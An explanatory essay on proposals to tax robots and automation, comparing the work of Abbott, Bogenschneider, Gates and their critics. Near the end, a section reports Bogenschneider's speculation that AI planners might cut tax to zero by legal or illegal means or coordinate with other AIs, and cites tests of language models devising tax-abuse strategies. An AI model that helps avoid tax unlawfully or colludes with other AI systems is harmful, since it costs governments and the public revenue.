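| Automation tax | Firms pay extra federal tax when they lay off workers because of automation | Raises many firms' taxes, adds complexity, and may prompt layoffs before the law takes effect |
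| Tax breaks for workers | Congress repeals the employer's wage taxes and lets firms deduct future wages early | Brings forward Social Security's insolvency unless other revenue replaces the tax |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Firms with high profits relative to their wage bill pay an amount that matches the wage taxes they avoid | None for their own version |
| Higher corporate tax rate | All companies pay more on their profits | May deter investment, makes fast deductions more valuable, and affects firms that do not automate |

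South Korea tried something like the first option in 2017, which newspapers reported as the world's first robot tax. The plan only reduced a tax break, as the tax scholar Shu-Yi Oei (2017) noted in *So about that Robot Tax…*. Businesses could deduct 3 to 7 per cent of their investment in automation equipment from their taxes, and the government proposed to lower that by up to two percentage points. Trimming an existing tax break is fairly easy, but it would be much harder for the US Treasury to measure how automated each firm is, as the first option requires. Abbott later told Tax Notes that machines do not always replace people one for one, and that firms would try to get around a narrow robot tax.

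More seriously, the layoff tax could speed up the decline of firms that still employ people. Hemel imagined an old bar, Moe's, that replaces one bartender with a machine, and a new bar, Bart's, that has used robots from the start. Only Moe's pays the tax, because Bart's never had anyone to lay off.

Meisel had proposed a tax similar to the corporate self-employment tax, but based on sales. Abbott and Bogenschneider preferred profits because a tax on sales would fall too heavily on discount retailers, which sell a lot at low margins. Meisel had chosen sales because companies can manipulate their profits more easily, and Bogenschneider's own research on multinationals suggests that Meisel was right to worry. A profits test would also hit firms that are very profitable for reasons unrelated to automation, such as the owner of a valuable patent.

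A higher corporate rate would raise money but might do nothing to slow automation. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a proportional tax on profits does not change a firm's decision to automate. If automating raises a firm's pre-tax profit from $100 to $110, its after-tax profit rises from $79 to $86.90 at a 21 per cent rate and from $65 to $71.50 at 35 per cent, so it automates either way. The result assumes that the tax falls on true profit, so it is less exact where firms deduct costs early or late.

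In the interview, Abbott recalled that he and Bogenschneider had ultimately favoured higher taxes on capital as the fairest solution. The article, however, does not rank the options, and it recommends a higher corporate rate only together with the other proposals.

### Influence and Gates's return to the subject

Abbott became the public advocate for the idea. He debated Ryan Avent, an economics columnist at *The Economist*, at an MIT Technology Review event. Avent won more of the audience's votes, according to Meredith Somers in *The case for taxing robots — or not*. Both agreed that taxes should shift from labour to capital. Abbott also said that a robot tax means taxing capital more than labour, which goes further than the neutrality he and Bogenschneider had called for as a minimum.

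Abbott then extended neutrality beyond tax in a book, *The Reasonable Robot*. According to JURIST's *A Review of “The Reasonable Robot”* (2020), he argued that the law should also not discriminate between people and AI in patents, accident liability or criminal law. On tax, he kept two of the article's ideas, disallowing deductions for automation and reducing the contributions that employers and workers pay towards welfare programmes.

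The article has also remained relevant in academic work. The Chinese journal *Economic Law Review* republished it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the current debate partly to earlier writing on whether tax systems favour machines and how governments should replace lost revenue. Abbott and Bogenschneider had addressed these two questions together. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes and for which AI companies often charge. The paper cites Abbott and Bogenschneider among its sources for a list of robot taxes that closely resembles their five options. It presents token taxes as an improvement because they depend on usage, which auditors can check.

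Gates took up the subject again in an August 2026 essay. Eleanor Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens*, reported his argument that employers pay payroll taxes on a worker but can usually write off a robot immediately. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he concluded. Abbott and Bogenschneider had made the same argument in 2017, although nothing shows that Gates got it from them.

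Abbott and Bogenschneider argued for neutrality mainly because it would let firms choose whichever worker was more efficient, whereas Gates wants the tax to slow automation a little and pay for retraining. He accepts "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". He would exempt uses of AI that are purely beneficial, such as making medicine cheaper, so officials would have to decide which uses qualify. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the proposal within days, according to Fortune (2026), though he did not object to higher taxes on the very rich.

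## "Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?", the 2020 article and its replies to critics

Bogenschneider wrote his second article on robot taxes alone. In it he compared the taxes that scholars had proposed, answered their critics, and asked whether machines that can plan their own taxes would pay any.

### Eleven robot taxes compared

He counted at least 11 proposals, including the five from 2018, and rated them on neutrality, avoidability, incentives and revenue. Avoidability is how easily a firm can escape the tax by rearranging its affairs, and revenue is how much the tax could raise. Bogenschneider used "incentives" to mean the tax deductions a firm gets for investing in machines, whereas economists usually mean the effect on efficient behaviour. The last column below comes from later in the article, where he predicted which taxes an advanced AI would favour.

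| Proposal | Neutral | Avoidability | Incentives | Revenue | AI would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for layoffs, like unemployment insurance | Yes | Low | Poor | Moderate | No |
| Wage tax on a robot's imaginary salary | Yes | Low | Moderate | High | No |
| Fewer deductions for firms that use robots | No | Moderate | Poor | Moderate | No |
| Value added tax (VAT) on robots' work | Yes | Low | Terrible | High | No |
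| Tax equal to the harm robots do to others (a Pigouvian tax) | No | High | Excellent | Low | Yes |
| Matching tax breaks for human workers | Yes | Not applicable | Excellent | Negative | If borrowing replaces the revenue |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Yes | Low | Poor | High | No |
| Yearly tax on a robot's rise in value | No | Low | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Automation fee paid into a public investment fund | No | Moderate | Terrible | Moderate | No |
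| Tradeable permits for robots | No | Highest | Excellent | Low | Yes |
| Higher corporate tax rate | No | High | Excellent | Moderate | Yes |

He called the ratings preliminary, gave few reasons for them and did not weight the criteria, so the table has no overall winner.

The imaginary salary, an idea of the Geneva tax professor Xavier Oberson, works well. Suppose the government taxes the bottling company's packing machine as if it earned the packer's $50,000 salary. The company then owes $3,825 in wage tax whether it uses the machine or the packer. The machine costs $55,825 and the packer $53,825, so the company hires the packer, as it would without tax. It can't avoid the tax by moving profit abroad, because the tax doesn't depend on profit. However, someone has to set the imaginary salary. If the machine does half of the packer's job and some work that nobody did before, the company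 will argue for a low figure, so describing avoidability as "low" seems optimistic.

VAT on robots' work is rated "terrible" for incentives, one of the two worst ratings. If a robot adds $60,000 of value a year, a 20 per cent VAT raises $12,000. Bogenschneider objected that the tax lacks the deductions that create incentives under an income tax. But an ordinary VAT lets a business reclaim the tax it pays on equipment. On a $100,000 robot, it would get $20,000 back almost at once, which works much like an immediate deduction. The rating is therefore too harsh, unless the government denies that refund for robots.

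### Lost productivity

Robert Atkinson set out the productivity objection in *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, a 2019 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. American output per hour had grown by only 1.2 per cent a year since 2008, half the rate of the previous 13 years, and Atkinson wanted more investment in machines. He also argued that a firm gets only about half of the total benefit of new equipment. Other firms get the rest, for example by hiring workers who have already learned to use it. On this view, tax breaks for machines make up for the benefits to other firms that the buyer would otherwise ignore.

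Bogenschneider replied that firms can buy too many robots. If tax leads a company to choose a machine that costs $52,000 over a packer who costs $50,000, removing the tax bias raises productivity. This is a good answer to the claim that robots are always the efficient choice, but it doesn't address Atkinson's argument about shared benefits. If the machine also brings other firms $5,000 of benefits, society gains when the company buys it.

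Bogenschneider answered the point about shared benefits by arguing that multinationals also crowd out local businesses. He gave the example of Starbucks, whose low tax bills help it outcompete European coffee shops. This may be true, but it concerns large firms against small ones, and a small bottler can buy a packing machine too. Atkinson's evidence is also incomplete, because it covers equipment and computers in general, and a self-checkout that only replaces a cashier may benefit other firms very little.

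Bogenschneider also repeated his complaint that economists ignore the harm from taxing wages, which he now attributed to their assumption that future benefits make up for payroll taxes. But in the standard theory, as Korinek and Lockwood summarise it in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), taxation reduces efficiency mainly by discouraging work.

His reply to Lawrence Summers, who had dismissed Gates's idea in 2017, was weaker. In a footnote, he guessed that Summers was thinking of the imaginary salary, and added that a proposal can be illogical within an economic model and still work in practice. That point is fair, but it isn't evidence that a robot tax would work.

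Bogenschneider could have cited Summers's own research. As ITIF recounts, Summers and Alan Auerbach estimated in 1979 that a 12 per cent tax credit for equipment would increase the stock of equipment by 18 per cent but draw money away from housing. They advised Congress to abolish the credit. Atkinson uses this example to argue that economists care too much about neutrality, but it also supports Bogenschneider's point that tax breaks can lead to too much investment in machines.

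### Capital moving abroad

Bogenschneider quotes a 2018 warning by the German tax scholar Joachim Englisch that extra taxes on robots would make a country "significantly less attractive as an investment location". Atkinson agreed and noted that other governments compete for mobile investment. Taiwan, for example, offered companies tax credits of up to 20 per cent on some technology.

Bogenschneider answered that capital flows towards high taxes. Firms build in New York, London and Frankfurt, and hardly ever in Caribbean tax havens. He explained this with the argument from his 2015 article that deductions are worth more where tax rates are high. His example was a dry cleaner in New York whose owner invests $100,000 and takes in $55,000 in the first year. The owner deducts half the investment and pays tax on only $5,000, so the high rate hardly matters to the decision to open.

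This reply doesn't succeed. New York can charge high taxes because its rich customers, skilled workers and reliable courts make businesses want to be there anyway. A dry cleaner is also a poor test of mobility, since it can't serve Manhattan customers from the Cayman Islands. In a draft of the article, Bogenschneider conceded that Ireland and Singapore had attracted mobile capital with tax incentives, but he called them exceptions. The published version does not mention them.

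The reply also counts against most robot taxes. If deductions attract factories, removing them for robots will deter factories. Bogenschneider rated five of the 11 proposals poor or terrible on incentives, so he more or less agreed with Englisch on those. His argument supports only taxes that keep the deductions, above all a higher corporate rate.

He also pointed out that South Korea had cut its tax break for automation without obvious harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. But the Korean cut was small, so it is weak evidence of what a larger tax would do.

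A better answer to Englisch is to tax something that cannot easily move. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax on the value of AI within a country raises the same revenue wherever the servers are, while a tax on the servers raises less as they move abroad. This result follows largely from how the simulation defines the two taxes, but the principle is sound. A country could likewise tax the bottling company on the bottles it sells there instead of on the machine that packs them.

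### Complexity and the definition of a robot

Englisch also expected "high administrative and compliance costs", especially from deciding what the tax covers. Orly Mazur asked whether a robot is any machine that replaces a job, and whether software that does a lawyer's work counts. Tatiana Falcao asked in the title of a 2018 article whether her dishwasher should pay the tax.

Bogenschneider replied that owners already classify their machines for tax. A dishwasher is a business asset in a café but not in a private kitchen. Owners report the use themselves, and the tax authority audits some of them. Officials also deal with harder questions, such as whether a small farm is a business or a hobby.

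He was right that tax law copes with a lot of complexity, but a tax on robots that replace workers depends on what owners would have done without them. The café owner knows where the dishwasher is, but a café that opened with one has no record of whether the owner would otherwise have hired someone. Owners would also have a reason to choose whichever classification was taxed less. Bogenschneider himself blamed widespread corporate tax avoidance on the American "check-the-box" rules, which let many businesses choose how the tax system classifies them.

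Software makes the problem of definition worse. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* raises the case of a search engine whose results later help train an AI model, and asks whether the electricity used by the search engine counts as AI use. *Position* rates automation levies low on auditability, whereas Bogenschneider thought firms would find a tax on layoffs hard to avoid. He did not solve the problem of definition, which remains a strong reason to prefer broader taxes.

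Bogenschneider also answered Hemel's point about engineers' pay by saying that accountants and tax law treat a purchased robot as a capital asset. That is true, but the engineers' wages are still taxed. He had a stronger answer to the claim that a firm could get the same deduction from another investment, because an investment outside the business, such as a bond, brings no deduction.

### A newer case for the tax and a newer objection

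If the reason for a robot tax is that the tax system favours machines, a neutral system removes that reason. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas give a reason that would apply even under a neutral system. When a firm replaces a worker, the worker has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven firms each pay workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Automating a task saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, but the firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5. Each further task is harder to automate, so the firms eventually stop, but they all earn lower profits than if they had all stopped sooner. A tax of $30 per task, equal to the loss that falls on the other six firms, corrects this.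 A basic income doesn't, because the payment is the same however many tasks a firm automates.

Atkinson would object that owners spend the money they save. But in this model, even if owners spent half of their profits in the industry, each firm would act as though it lost $8.75 instead of $5, still far below $35.

The result depends much more on what happens to wages. If new jobs replace all the lost pay, firms automate the right amount. If the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little and should get a subsidy. Atkinson's history is encouraging, since American employment grew as fast as the labour force from 1850 to 2015. Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses. Both findings can be true, because the new jobs may go to other people. But an industry's sales depend on everyone's wages, so the losses of displaced workers alone don't prove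 that firms automate too much.

Falk and Tsoukalas admit that their tax requires data on how much each firm automates, and that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad. Englisch raised much the same problems. Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records could give a good enough estimate of each firm's automation. Bogenschneider had called this kind of tax "administratively unworkable".

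Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, oppose any fixed tax rate on automation because nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. In their model, a tax designed for AI that replaces workers does great harm if AI helps them instead. They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when real wages rise. They would also equalise the taxes on capital and labour, preserving the neutrality that Abbott and Bogenschneider wanted.

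Korinek and Lockwood make the more basic objection that a tax on packing machines discourages useful investment. They share Bogenschneider's worry that wage taxes will bring in less as AI takes over work, but they would replace the money with a steady tax on consumption, which reaches wages, profits and existing wealth without discouraging that investment. They accept taxes on robot services provided that only final consumers pay them, which is close to the VAT that Bogenschneider rated badly.

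They would tax robots directly only if autonomous AI systems produced most of the economy's output and absorbed a growing share of its resources. In their simplest model of that world, the best tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent.

This is a strong argument against relying on robot taxes for revenue today. It does not refute *The AI Layoff Trap*, because Korinek and Lockwood leave aside taxes meant to change harmful behaviour.

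Bogenschneider opposed reserving the revenue for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He argued that a new tax should normally go into the general budget and be justified on that basis. If governments did reserve the money, he thought children's healthcare and early education would bring a better return. The federal government spent about $6.25 on the elderly for every dollar it spent on children. Falk and Tsoukalas offer one good reason to reserve the money for retraining, which would raise displaced workers' pay and so reduce the need for the tax.

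### Where an AI would get its norms

Multinationals could pay less tax than they do, even allowing for the risk of an audit. Tax scholars attribute this to social norms, taxpayers' shared habits and feelings about how much they ought to pay. Bogenschneider asked what would happen if an AI without those feelings did the planning. He expected AI to master "factual structuring", or arranging the facts of a business so that less of its income is taxable. The bottling group did this by having a sister company in a low-tax country own its software.

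He suggested that an AI's creators might program their own norms into it, or that it might learn norms from the internet. It might also have no norms, and cut its tax bill to zero by legal or illegal means. Or it might realise that if every AI did this, governments would run out of money and every AI would lose. It might then coordinate with other AIs to pay.

He left out the most likely source, the client. A company's directors can tell an AI how aggressive to be, just as they tell their accountants, and the company still owes the tax and any penalties. The AI's own norms matter when its instructions are vague or it ignores them.

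*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested some of this by asking language models to fill in a missing step in known tax strategies and to devise whole strategies from the relevant law. An expert graded the strategies. No model consistently produced workable ones, but OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, produced one that appeared new and workable. AI has improved greatly since then, so Bogenschneider's prediction that machines would learn tax planning looks right.

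The same skill can help governments, because a tax authority that finds a loophole first can close it. That was one aim of the 2025 test. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes work on a similar tool, which translates legal language into a formal language that planning software can use.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested whether language models cooperate in a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by letting the others contribute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o consistently behaved well, DeepSeek-R1 was middling and Llama 3.3 70B was erratic. Behaviour was worse overall in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar temptation. AI systems evidently don't share one set of norms. None of these experiments tested whether an AI would volunteer to pay tax.

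### Tax actualing and the forecast

Bogenschneider coined the term "tax actualing" for using AI to predict the effects of a tax from data on what people and companies actually pay, instead of from an economic model. For example, an economist assessing a tax on packing machines might assume that all bottlers respond in a similar way. An AI with full data would forecast how each bottler, supplier and worker would respond, and add up the results. He thought this would remove much of the ideology from tax policy.

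Payment records show what firms did under existing taxes, but forecasting the effect of a new tax also requires an assumption about why they did it, so more data would help but would not be enough. Bogenschneider accepted that the AI would need "causal hypotheses", which means it would still be using a model, though perhaps a much better one. He had criticised other tax scholars for neglecting this question of cause and effect. He also accepted that cash flows would not reveal everything people want, such as an eight-hour working day.

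He then made his boldest prediction, that advanced AIs would choose to pay income tax at high rates. He argued that they would see that high rates go with fast growth, conclude that deductions encourage firms to reinvest, and accept the tax because they want that growth. The prediction depends on several assumptions.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| High income tax rates cause growth | Weak. Many rich countries have high rates, but this doesn't show that the rates made them rich |
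| AIs will have the data to discover this | Plausible, if the effect exists and governments share the data |
| AIs will want growth and have income of their own to tax | None in the article. At present the owner of an AI system receives the income and owes the tax |
| AIs will coordinate, although each gains if only the others pay | Mixed results in games, and none on tax |
| The tax will treat humans and AIs neutrally (his own condition) | Not true now, by his own account |

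Even if every premise held, an AI that favours a high tax rate might not pay much tax. Bogenschneider thought AIs would favour four of the 11 proposals, the same four he rated excellent on incentives. He rated three of them easy to avoid, and the fourth, tax breaks for workers, loses revenue. An AI could support a 35 per cent rate for the sake of its deductions and still report its profits in the Cayman Islands.

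In the last pages of the article, Bogenschneider called tax avoidance by machines "extraordinarily problematic" and warned that AIs might adopt norms of heavy avoidance. The evidence since 2020 supports that warning better than it supports his forecast.
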